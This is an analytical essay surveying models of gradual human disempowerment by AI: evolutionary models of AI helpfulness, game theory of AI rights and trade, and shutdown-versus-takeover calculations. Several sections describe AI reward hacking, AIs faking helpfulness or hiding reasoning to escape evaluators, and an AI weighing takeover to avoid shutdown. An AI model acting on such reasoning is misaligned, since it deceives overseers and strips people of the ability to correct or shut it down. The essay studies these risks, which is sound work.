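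Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), although it is part of an argument against his own industry's race. He noted that problems Aguirre and others had long predicted, such as AIs that cheat on the measure of success in their training, now occur in real systems. Those predictions give the analogy less support than they might seem to, because they concerned AIs that misbehave, whereas the slow executive loses control to staff who mean well.

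If Aguirre is right, humans' share of power would fall even if they started with full control, and the first company to build superintelligence would not control it for long. Governments and companies racing to build it for power would therefore be unable to keep that power.

### Proposals that fall apart

Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in an earlier essay, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treated gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers succeed in aligning each AI with its user. People would voluntarily hand over power, "in a vicious cycle", until AIs controlled the future and a growing share of real resources. He thought humans were unlikely to survive long afterwards.

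Mowshowitz's more recent claim that alternatives to AI rule would collapse is partly a judgement on the plans people have offered. Boaz Barak, for example, hopes to keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, but he thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz points out that even a better path would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak's arrangement would last only if somebody could limit that speed.

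Mowshowitz also quotes a broader claim by an OpenAI employee who writes as roon. In roon's view, the organisations that have done best over the last few decades are those that bet on machines, and whatever their original goals, they end up "giving more of oneself to it". This describes an attractor, but it is an insider's impression of which organisations succeeded, and it provides little evidence about those that adopted computers eagerly and failed.

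Mowshowitz writes that the alternatives would fall apart "as far as I can tell", and he would welcome a better plan. The failure of every proposal so far is a good reason to doubt the next one, but a claim about all possible mixed arrangements needs a reason that also covers plans nobody has thought of yet. The argument from drift comes closest, so his general claim is only as strong as that argument.

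He and Aguirre both favour not building superintelligence over relying on a balance of power with it, which neither expects to hold. On his site Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computing power of AI systems, which governments would enforce through law and hardware, and strict legal liability for developers of highly autonomous general AI. People would keep using less autonomous AI as a tool.

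### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects above all that feedback between institutions only makes things worse for people in Kulveit and colleagues' account. He also criticises Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He thinks such accounts leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that push back against a change, and assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while society slides toward catastrophe and hardly resists.

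Part of that reaction could come before AI does much harm, because people may act on what they expect from it. Their reaction may change AI's course, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop or use AI. If many people believe a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could then prevent it from coming true.

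Jedlička gives historical examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects results to vary by place, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. That casts doubt on Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

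The history supports him only in part. The riots happened, but the looms and threshing machines spread anyway, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Some of his mechanisms would also help AI. Workers and investors who depend on the AI industry could form a bloc that defends it, and people who grow attached to AI companions may speak up for them. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He has shown that it is open to dispute whether the feedback reinforces the drift or counteracts it, but he does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and weak resistance would only slow the drift.

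Kulveit and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their paper contains a partial answer. They expect AI-equipped security forces to predict unrest and stop it early, and they think AI-made culture could make it harder for people to organise. They also see room for people to act, and suggest measuring human influence, limiting how much influence AI accumulates and strengthening human control, although they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

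Much of this dispute may depend on when people resist. In the example of the state above, a complete tax strike would cost the government 62% of its revenue in year 20, but at most 11% in year 50. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Every successful revolution so far has taken place in a society that needed its workers and soldiers, so history offers little evidence about a revolt that comes after that need has gone.

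### Would owners keep control?

Other critics accept that most people could lose their influence but doubt that AIs would gain it. Shareholders already profit from companies they do not understand, whose chief executives miss much of what their staff do. If AIs obey their owners, companies run by AI would also keep paying shareholders, who could spend the money as they liked. Power would then gather in the hands of a few rich people or a dictator, but humans would still hold most of it.

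Critics of this case want a plausible account, step by step, of how AIs would end up using the world's resources for purposes no human wants. They argue that somebody would have to take the shareholders' money, and that if people were going hungry while AI companies built ever more data centres, a politician could presumably win an election by promising to feed them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that AI concentrates power among a few people, but respond that AI labour may be too fast, large in scale and complex for its owners to supervise, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. On this view, rich shareholders could be relatively disempowered, keeping their income but losing their say over what the economy does.

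One of the authors went further in a reply to critics, agreeing with much of their objection. The author conceded that the paper does little to explain how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and suggested that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. But the author still thought serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the critics' assumptions failed completely, and expected their assumption about AI rights to weaken first. An AI that can own property could keep profits that would otherwise go to shareholders.

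A related objection is that an obedient AI adviser that foresees a disaster can warn its user and help people agree on a way to avoid it. Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that people want contradictory things. Someone who doesn't want to hear bad news or question a cherished belief may get the adviser they asked for and still end up badly off.

Some losses of influence might also happen only once. Suppose misaligned AIs own 1% of all resources and spend everything on gaining influence, while people own 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AIs would then have about 9% of the influence. If the balance stayed there, the mixed arrangement would last, and a human majority could even tax the AIs to regain some influence. But if the AIs turned their extra influence into more resources every year, the loss would compound.

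Shareholders' claims also depend on the courts and police that enforce them. If AIs come to draft the laws, judge the cases and do the policing, shareholders will rely on AIs to protect their claims against other AIs. Shareholders will also depend on a government that may need the company's taxes much more than it needs them.

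## The view that mutual dependence can hold the middle

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions served people because they needed people, and that AI is ending that need. Writers who hope that shared power can last point to AI's need for people to build the data centres, keep the power on and restart the systems when they fail. While people do that work, AI may have a reason to look after them.

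Samuel Butler, later the author of *Erewhon*, gave an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He thought that machines were evolving and would eventually rule the earth, but that they would probably treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and mend them and to rework their scrap.

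Butler described people living under the machines rather than sharing power with them. Like horses and dogs under people, they would be better off than in the wild but have no say. Machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he expected people to help them do. His letter ends by urging readers to destroy every machine. The later history of horses shows how such dependence can end. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work.

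### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao, finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, test Butler's conjecture with a model of evolution. In their sense, AI systems reproduce when companies deploy more copies of them. The systems also vary through training and compete for computing power. A behaviour spreads if the systems that have it end up with more copies, even if no system intends this.

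In the model, dependence alone does not favour kindness. If helpful AIs make people richer and better at running data centres, every AI gains, including those that never helped, but only the helpers give anything up, so they fall behind. Helping can survive only if helpers receive something that the others do not.

Shared failures can provide that advantage. A lineage is a set of copies with the same inherited behaviour, such as one company's family of models. Its copies share hardware, power supplies and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so one flaw or shutdown can stop them all at once. If people then restore the helpful copies first, helping works as insurance. The lineage pays a little in ordinary times and collects after a disaster. The model uses these quantities:

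- p is the chance of such a shock in one cycle of training and deployment. A cycle lasts between three months and a year, so p = 0.02 means one shock every 12 to 50 years on average.
- c is the cost of helping, as the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up instead of spending them on more copies.
- s is the accuracy with which people reward helpers. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 is perfect and s = 0.5 is no better than chance.
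- r = 2s − 1 is the gap between those two probabilities.
- h_H is the human capacity to restore AI, measured in copies brought back after a shock for each copy that people choose to restore.
- h_A is the AI's capacity to restore itself, measured in copies brought back for each copy in the lineage.

Let f be the share of its activity that a lineage devotes to helping. In an ordinary cycle, its numbers grow in proportion to 1 − cf, so helping slows it down. In a shock, its numbers change by the factor h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f·r·h_H, so helping brings more copies back. Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, which means that the winner in the long run is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from a constant, that average is

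p · log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) · log(1 − cf)

An example shows why a mixture wins. Five lineages go through 100 cycles that include two shocks, with p = 0.02, c = 0.10, perfect accuracy and no self-repair.

| Share of activity that helps people | Final size, relative to the best of the five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.006 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock wipes it out. The lineage that always helps recovers best from both shocks but loses a tenth of its growth in each of the other 98 cycles.

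### How much helping selection favours

Lo and Zhao find the share at which that average is highest:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are common or helping takes few resources. The term with 1 − s subtracts for copies that people restore even though they never helped. The term with h_A/h_H subtracts for the AI's own repairs, which protect it whether or not it helps. If people restore copies at random, selection favours no helping at all.

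For p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, people's share is 0.20 if accuracy is perfect and there is no self-repair. The table shows how far each condition can depart from its ideal value while the other stays at its own, and the tighter limits that apply if people need a share of 0.10 to survive.

| Condition | Limit for any helping | Limit for a share of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-repair as a fraction of human capacity | Below about 0.204 | Below about 0.102 |
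| Accuracy of human rewards | Above about 0.855 | Above about 0.915 |

The incentive would vanish even if AI had only a fifth of people's capacity for repair. Small faults also add up. If people are right 95% of the time and AI can do a twentieth as much repair as they can, the share falls to about 0.09. Either fault alone would leave it near 0.15.

Making AI more reliable also weakens the incentive, because the share cannot exceed p/c while rescue is the only reward. Halving the chance of a shock halves the largest possible share to 0.10. Engineers who make AI more robust for good reasons would therefore also remove a reason for it to help.

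Rewards in ordinary times have a stronger effect than rescue. Suppose accuracy is still perfect and there is still no self-repair, but people also give each helper extra resources worth 5% of its normal output. The favoured share doubles to 0.40, and at 8% it reaches 1. Full helping is favoured whenever r times the reward is at least the cost c. Such regular rewards do not require disasters, and they resemble the bargain behind proposals to give AIs property and contracts.

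### How much help people need

A positive share of helping may still be too small to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao represent the growth rate of the human population with one equation:

human growth = γ + Λ(ν) · [f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, and ν is the number of AI copies per person. The function Λ(ν) measures AI's influence on people's lives and rises with ν. Each unit of helpful activity adds β₊ to growth, and each unit of other activity subtracts β₋. As ν rises, the term in brackets has a larger effect on growth.

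If AI's influence can grow without limit, people need a helping share above β₋/(β₊ + β₋) to survive. A requirement of 0.10 therefore assumes that each unit of helpful activity does nine times as much good as a unit of other activity does harm. If the good and the harm were equal, the requirement would be 0.50, and people would not survive even in the example's best case, 0.20. If AI's influence has a ceiling, ordinary human growth can offset some of the harm. With a low enough ceiling, people would survive even if AI never helped.

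The equation is the weakest part of the model. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they assume these effects rather than derive them from production, consumption or the division of resources. The equation counts any activity not spent on helping as harmful. This may overstate the harm, since an AI that reinvests all its earnings may have made them by selling people something useful. But the equation may understate the harm from an AI that serves its owner well while outbidding everyone else for land and electricity.

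The equation also assumes that benefits to people lead to more births. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries have grown richer, and in many countries they are already too low to keep the population steady. Help that makes people healthier and wealthier therefore need not increase their numbers. The assumption that γ is positive also supports the model's most reassuring result, that people recover when AI collapses.

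### How the need wears away

Even if people start with enough help, the conditions behind it can erode in three ways. In the first, a lineage spends resources on its own repair capacity instead of on helping. With perfect accuracy and c = 0.10, a lineage that gives up 1% of its resources to help people gets restoration worth 10% of h_H in return. If spending the same 1% on self-repair restores more than that, selection switches completely to self-repair, and the helping share drops from 0.20 to zero. The lineage still spends 2% of its resources on insurance, but none of that goes to helping people.

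That abrupt switch would be hard to predict. Self-repair that requires no resources reduces helping gradually, so people would have some warning. If self-repair requires investment, helping stays at its full level until investing becomes the better option.

Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people have a fixed total capacity for repair and AI's own capacity starts at 5% of the human capacity available to each copy. The favoured share is initially 0.151. It falls below 0.10 when the number of AIs has slightly more than doubled, and to 0.004 when the number has quadrupled. Helping eventually disappears for good if AI can keep growing without human repair. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing the number of AIs, and helping may return after them.

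How much dilution matters depends on the kind of repair. Technicians who replace burnt-out chips can serve only a limited number of machines, but a correction to shared software fixes every copy at once. Lo and Zhao treat repair in the second way when they let human capacity depend on population.

The third threat comes from people. Checking which AIs have helped takes effort, but everyone may benefit, including those who don't check. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into careful ones, who make the effort to check, and indiscriminate ones, who restore AIs at random. If both groups benefit equally, the careful group disappears, and AIs lose their reason to help.

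If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many careful people there are at the start. In the running example with no self-repair, about 71% of people must check perfectly before selection favours any helping, because the others lower the average accuracy. With a self-repair share of 0.10, about 83% must do so. Carefulness spreads only above a still higher threshold, where the private benefit is enough to make checking worthwhile. Below that threshold, each person who stops checking makes it less worthwhile for the rest.

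Lo and Zhao model carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, which is hard to take literally because companies and governments decide which systems to restore, and they can change policy in a week. The free-riding problem still applies to them, since a firm that audits its AI carefully pays for a benefit that its competitors share. But a state can fund the audits through taxes or make them compulsory, and the model includes no such institution.

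### A balance or two fates

Lo and Zhao next let human repair capacity, previously independent of population size, grow and shrink with it. This creates feedback between people and AI, and the result depends on whether AI can repair itself.

If AI cannot sustain itself without people, it cannot drive human numbers to zero under the model's assumptions, because a shrinking population weakens the AI too. In one simulation, selection favours a helping share of 0.20, but people need 0.32. AI multiplies, people decline, AI collapses, people recover, and AI starts to grow again.

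This is the closest the model comes to a lasting middle, but it is a cycle, not a steady balance. The theorem guarantees only that human numbers do not shrink toward zero forever. They could still become very small, and a real population of a few thousand scattered survivors might not recover as a smooth equation does. The theorem also does not show whether the two populations eventually settle or keep fluctuating.

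If AI can repair itself and grow quickly without people, the feedback reverses. Once the favoured helping share exceeds what people need, human numbers grow, human repair becomes more valuable, and the share never falls below the requirement again. If the share never exceeds the requirement, human numbers generally decline, and the decline reinforces itself. The exception is when the share gradually approaches exactly the required level without exceeding it.

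Chance can decide between these outcomes. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, and people got past the threshold within ten human generations in 52% of them. AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation of one run where people succeeded, compared with one shock in a run where they failed. The early shocks slowed AI's growth and gave people time to build up their repair capacity.

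This version therefore has a threshold between two outcomes, much like the tipping version of the equation for the human share. These outcomes differ from full human control and full AI dominance, though. In the good one, people and AI both multiply without limit, and the model does not specify who makes the decisions.

For superintelligence, the important question is how long AI would be unable to repair itself. Finding a fault in software is an intellectual task, so by definition a superintelligence would do it better than people. Replacing a transformer or running a chip factory also takes physical labor, and people would keep that advantage until robots could do the work. Governments might then forbid AI to run its own repairs, but owners and countries that allowed it would recover from failures faster.

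A merger would make dependence harder to escape. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that explored symbiogenesis, in which several organisms combine into a new form of life, as an alternative to treating AI as either a ruler or a tool. Mitochondria came about this way, but they kept very little control.

### What happens when restrictions end

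People now influence AIs more directly than through repair, because they decide which systems to deploy and fund. Lo and Zhao model this influence as a penalty that reduces the reproduction of any AI that evaluators judge unhelpful. Selfishness remains an advantage if the penalty is too weak, but too strong a penalty can favour AIs that fake helpfulness or escape the evaluators, because honest AIs still suffer when evaluators misjudge them.

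In Lo and Zhao's example, helping takes 10% of resources, faking it takes 15%, escaping takes 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Genuine helping is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's growth. If faking took 11%, no penalty would make genuine helping the best strategy. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning led the models to hide it.

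A well-chosen penalty makes AI helpful only while the penalty lasts. Once restrictions end, selection favours whatever behaviour does best under the new conditions. If people then restore AIs at random, helping uses 5% of resources, and there are 50 AI cycles in a human generation, the ratio of fully helpful copies to selfish ones falls by about 92% within that generation.

The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people kept rewarding helpers after the restrictions ended. The average helping share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation, although it was heading for 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. It took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to those levels, which is roughly 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year, or 50 to about 180 years at one a month. In the case heading for 0.20, people needed a share of one third,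 so they could have had good results for generations before the share fell too low.

Control can also weaken before anyone lifts it. People who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to judge it, and Lo and Zhao show that evolution may preserve too little human independence if AI rarely fails.

### Testing the insurance

Mixing benefits a lineage only if its copies choose separately. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage cannot mix, and selection favours either full helping or none. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, it then favours full helping only if AI self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%. With no self-repair, people must reward helpers with at least 99.4% accuracy. Real lineages probably fall between the two cases, because copies of a model share weights and often behave alike, but they also do different jobs, so a company could have some of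 them help and others earn money.

Lo and Zhao also tested how demanding the conditions are by drawing 400,000 parameter combinations, all without self-repair, from ranges they considered illustrative. Selection favoured enough helping for humans to survive in 2.4% of the combinations.

| Change to the ranges | Combinations with enough helping |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| People need less help | 5.5% |
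| People reward helpers more accurately | 10.4% |
| Shocks happen more often | 11.9% |
| Helping costs less | 20.1% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Only a reward of 20% in ordinary times | 36.4% |

These figures are not chances of survival, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Lo and Zhao stress that there is no record of the right kind of shock from which to estimate p. In the table, no single improvement is enough, but several moderate ones together might be. Adding self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, with the other ranges unchanged, eliminates helping in 95% of the draws.

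The more basic doubt is that companies would do the restoring. If a company's model fails, its engineers will restart the copies that earn the company money, whether or not those copies help humanity. The accuracy s would then measure how well private profit matches the public good. Companies also choose their models deliberately, and laws can change what they choose, so selection by competition is only part of the process. Butler recognised the role of human choice in 1863, when he suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals.

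### Mutual benefit and restraint

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, Somyajit Chakraborty assumes that humans and AI benefit each other and asks whether the relationship would be stable, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether competition would produce helpful AI.

The stability theorem's condition is that restraining effects outweigh reinforcing ones. Mutual benefit is on the destabilising side, because two parties that help each other grow reinforce any change until something else limits it. Under further assumptions, more mutual benefit raises the levels at which both sides settle, but restraint keeps them there. Coexistence in the theorem means any resting point, including one that is bad for people.

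Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Across 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. The simulations have several possible end states, so they cannot satisfy the theorem's condition, which allows only one. The closeness of 52.5% to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence, since both numbers depend on the researchers' choice of settings.

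In Chakraborty's simulations, removing governance from the society reduced its coexistence score from 0.991 to 0.320 and led to domination. Excessive governance prevented domination but scored only 0.352. That score is low partly because the definition of coexistence requires high AI development as well as high human viability, and someone who wants people to keep their power might accept less AI development. A better reason to avoid excessive governance is that the heavily governed society took 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance itself, while the moderately governed one recovered from every kind of shock in 7.4 or less. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies.

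Neither model includes bargaining, which is how dependence usually turns into power. Dockworkers have power because ships cannot be unloaded without them and they can all stop work together. Butler's machines depend on people just as much, but he imagines people living like contented domestic animals and never going on strike. In Lo and Zhao's model, s comes closest to measuring this power, because people influence AI only to the extent that they can withhold repairs from AIs that do not help them.

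People also differ greatly in how much they could withhold from AI. AI depends on the engineers who run chip factories, the operators of power grids and the staff of a few large companies far more than on most other people. If it came to depend only on them, humans might keep a large share of power, but these groups would hold it, and everyone else would have to hope they used it well.

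## The view that trade and law can hold the middle

Trade might protect people even after AI stops depending on them, because two parties can both gain from an exchange even if each could manage without it. Peace could then last as long as each side expects to gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to create that expectation by law. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They would give AIs the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. Their aim is to make humans safer, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically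 valuable work, and it assumes these systems will have some goals that humans do not share.

### A game in which attack is the best move

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If the AI pursues goals of its own, its owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and courts and police would back the owner. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this.

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Ignoring means just pursuing one's own aims.

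| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumptions that war is destructive and that it is better to attack than to be caught defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

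Threats of punishment do not help in this game, because the AI already expects humans to delete it. A ban on deleting AIs helps only for some payoffs, since it takes value from humans and gives it to AIs. An AI must get more than 1,000 to choose obeying over attacking, and humans must get more than 3,000 to choose exploiting the AI over leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that cost them money.

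### Many small bargains

Humans and AIs could not rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue. But a court can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay damages for breaking the deal.

Each completed exchange in the model earns both sides 3 points and lets them trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. A surprise attack earns 5,000 points, while 1,667 exchanges earn each side 5,001. Parties that expect to trade at least that many times do better by keeping the peace.

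That calculation gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein remark in a footnote that discounting the future would generally only raise the number of exchanges needed, but with heavy enough discounting, no number is enough. Let d be the discount factor, the value now of one unit received a period later. An endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.99, the whole series is worth 300. With one exchange a day, the parties need only value next year's gains at a little over 80% of today's. With one exchange a year, even a 0.1% yearly chance that the relationship ends would make attack the better choice. The gain per exchange might grow as both sides become richer, however, in which case less patience would be needed.

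Trade also leaves mutual attack as a possible outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The further the value of trade exceeds 5,000, the more the two sides can suspect each other and still keep the peace.

| Value of trade to each side | Exchanges needed | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still the better choice |
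|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 83% |

When trade is more valuable, a wider range of starting conditions therefore leads to peace. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help even if it changed none of the payoffs, because it would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and none of the evidence involves a party whose abilities grow as fast as AI's.

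### Changing the players

The first advanced AIs will face particular companies and governments, not humanity as a whole. One extension of the game therefore changes who the human player is and how much each side relies on the other.

In the extension, if AI manages supply chains and power grids but people still run the power stations and data centres, peace is worth 3,500 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 4,000 to the AI, so the AI still attacks. If AI relies heavily on human labour, peace is worth 4,000 and a surprise attack only 3,000, which makes the game a stag hunt. Humans then do better by keeping the peace unless they put the chance of an AI attack above 80%. For the AI, the threshold is a 67% chance of a human attack.

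An AI and the company that built it start out in a similar position. A young AI needs the company's computers, and if it ruins the company, a rival's AI may replace it, so a surprise attack is worth 1,500 to it and peace is worth 4,000. Once the AI can run elsewhere, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to it, and both sides attack again. A government that has built AI into its defences also plays a stag hunt with it, since an AI that seized power would inherit machinery that would soon break down.

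A further version gives each side a middle option. The AI can make its removal damaging without attacking. The government can give the AI more computing power in stages and a minority share of political power, while keeping humans essential to the infrastructure. If both choose the middle option, each gets 4,800. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium under these payoffs, because neither side gains by switching away from it alone, although this version treats the middle outcome as the only one.

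All these payoffs are invented, so they show how much dependence peace would require, not how much will exist. Each game in the extension also has only two players. The company's case has the same weakness as Butler's argument.

### Why a superintelligence might leave people something

Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts with a harder case in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, in which a superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and doing so costs less than tolerating it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

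Suppose that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength. People can move part of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI may do better by taking a little each year than by taking everything once. Let S be the gain from stealing everything in the first year, s the yearly gain after people have left, and T the yearly gain from taking a moderate amount. The AI takes the moderate amount if

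d(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose plunder gives the AI S = 10 at once and s = 2 in each later period, while moderation gives it T = 4 in every period. The AI restrains itself when its discount factor d, the weight it gives each period relative to the one before, is at least 0.75. At d = 0.9, moderation is worth 40 and plunder 28.

The same inequality applies if one AI dominates and people have nowhere to go. People produce less when they are plundered, so a patient AI would tax them instead. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why rulers with a lasting stake in a territory leave their subjects some of what they produce.

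Even an AI that can rob people only once might trade. If people produce only what they need to live, there is little to steal, and a patient enough AI will pay them in advance to produce more. This part of the model draws on a study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Thompson concludes that an AI would plunder without restraint only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because copies of it could last indefinitely.

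His ranking of the payoffs assumes that the AI gets less from a territory after plundering it (s) than from taxing the people there (T). If the AI could work the mines better than the people do, s would be greater than T, and the inequality would fail for every value of d. A patient AI would then gain even more from removing people than an impatient one.

Surviving under a dominant AI is different from sharing power with it. People it taxes live on its terms. Thompson extends the reasoning to enslaved people, whom a patient owner would feed, educate and keep healthy to get more work from them. Such people would have almost no power. In his model, people have real power mainly when a government can punish the AI.

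### When an AI would rather fight

Patience has the opposite effect in the model that Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses to study shutdown. An AI earns 1 in each period while it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability h in each period, so cooperation is worth 1/(1 − d(1 − h)). It can instead take control at a one-time cost. It then earns nothing in the first period and 1 in every later one, which is worth d/(1 − d) before the cost. Takeover is the better choice if it costs less than

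d/(1 − d) − 1/(1 − d(1 − h))

The first and third rows of the table are Saklakov's examples, and the others follow from the formula.

| Discount factor d | Chance of shutdown per period h | Highest cost at which the AI still takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.90 | 1% | It would not, even at no cost |

A patient AI in Thompson's model protects what people will produce in future, while in this model it protects its own future from people. An AI that trades with people could have both motives, since it might lose the gains from trade if it took over. With d = 0.99 and h = 1%, trade would have to nearly double the AI's earnings before it preferred peace to a takeover that cost nothing.

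Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which exaggerates the AI's temptation to seize power. His table still shows a problem for shared power, because humans can make the AI less hostile by making shutdown rarer, but the ability to shut it down is a large part of the power they hold.

He then lets humans respond. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans who know this shut it down first, and he concludes that no stable peace exists. If the AI would lose by fighting, both sides can keep the peace. He conjectures that in a world with several AIs, one with something to gain from fighting could draw the others into conflict.

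### What comparative advantage leaves unprotected

All of these arguments depend on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people. They think trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a task. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

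An AI devoted to finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use more of its computing power to find primes. This works if the AI is short of something that people do not need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, it would use less by doing the work itself than by keeping people alive.

People can gain from trading with an AI without being safe from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of a worker's maintenance saves an AI computing time worth $50, and the AI pays $20 for it. Over 2,000 hours a year, the worker earns $40,000 and the AI gains $60,000. The worker also needs land and electricity to live, and the AI could use the same land and electricity to earn $500,000 a year. If it seized them and lost the worker's labor, it would be $440,000 a year better off. At d = 0.9 that is worth $4.4 million, so the AI gains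 from the seizure unless it costs more than $4.4 million to carry out.

If the law stops the seizure, a worker who owns the land can stay there. A tenant can be outbid, because the AI can offer the landlord up to $500,000 a year, while the tenant would earn only $100,000 even if the AI paid the full $50 an hour. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of outbidding. Landowners would be safe only as long as somebody enforced their title, and Tegmark's libertarian utopia assumes that somebody would.

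Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply, but they reply that a more capable AI could remove the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. Computing power might then be the scarce resource. They also suggest that people could threaten to destroy what the AI wants. That threat might protect people, but it would do so by deterrence, even if people had nothing to sell.

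### The commitment problem

War destroys resources that two enemies could have divided between them. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning all that remained, each would expect to end up with 40%. Both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than 40%, so why anyone fights is a puzzle. The political scientists James Fearon, in 1995, and Robert Powell, in 2006, argued that some wars result from a commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms after the balance has changed, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

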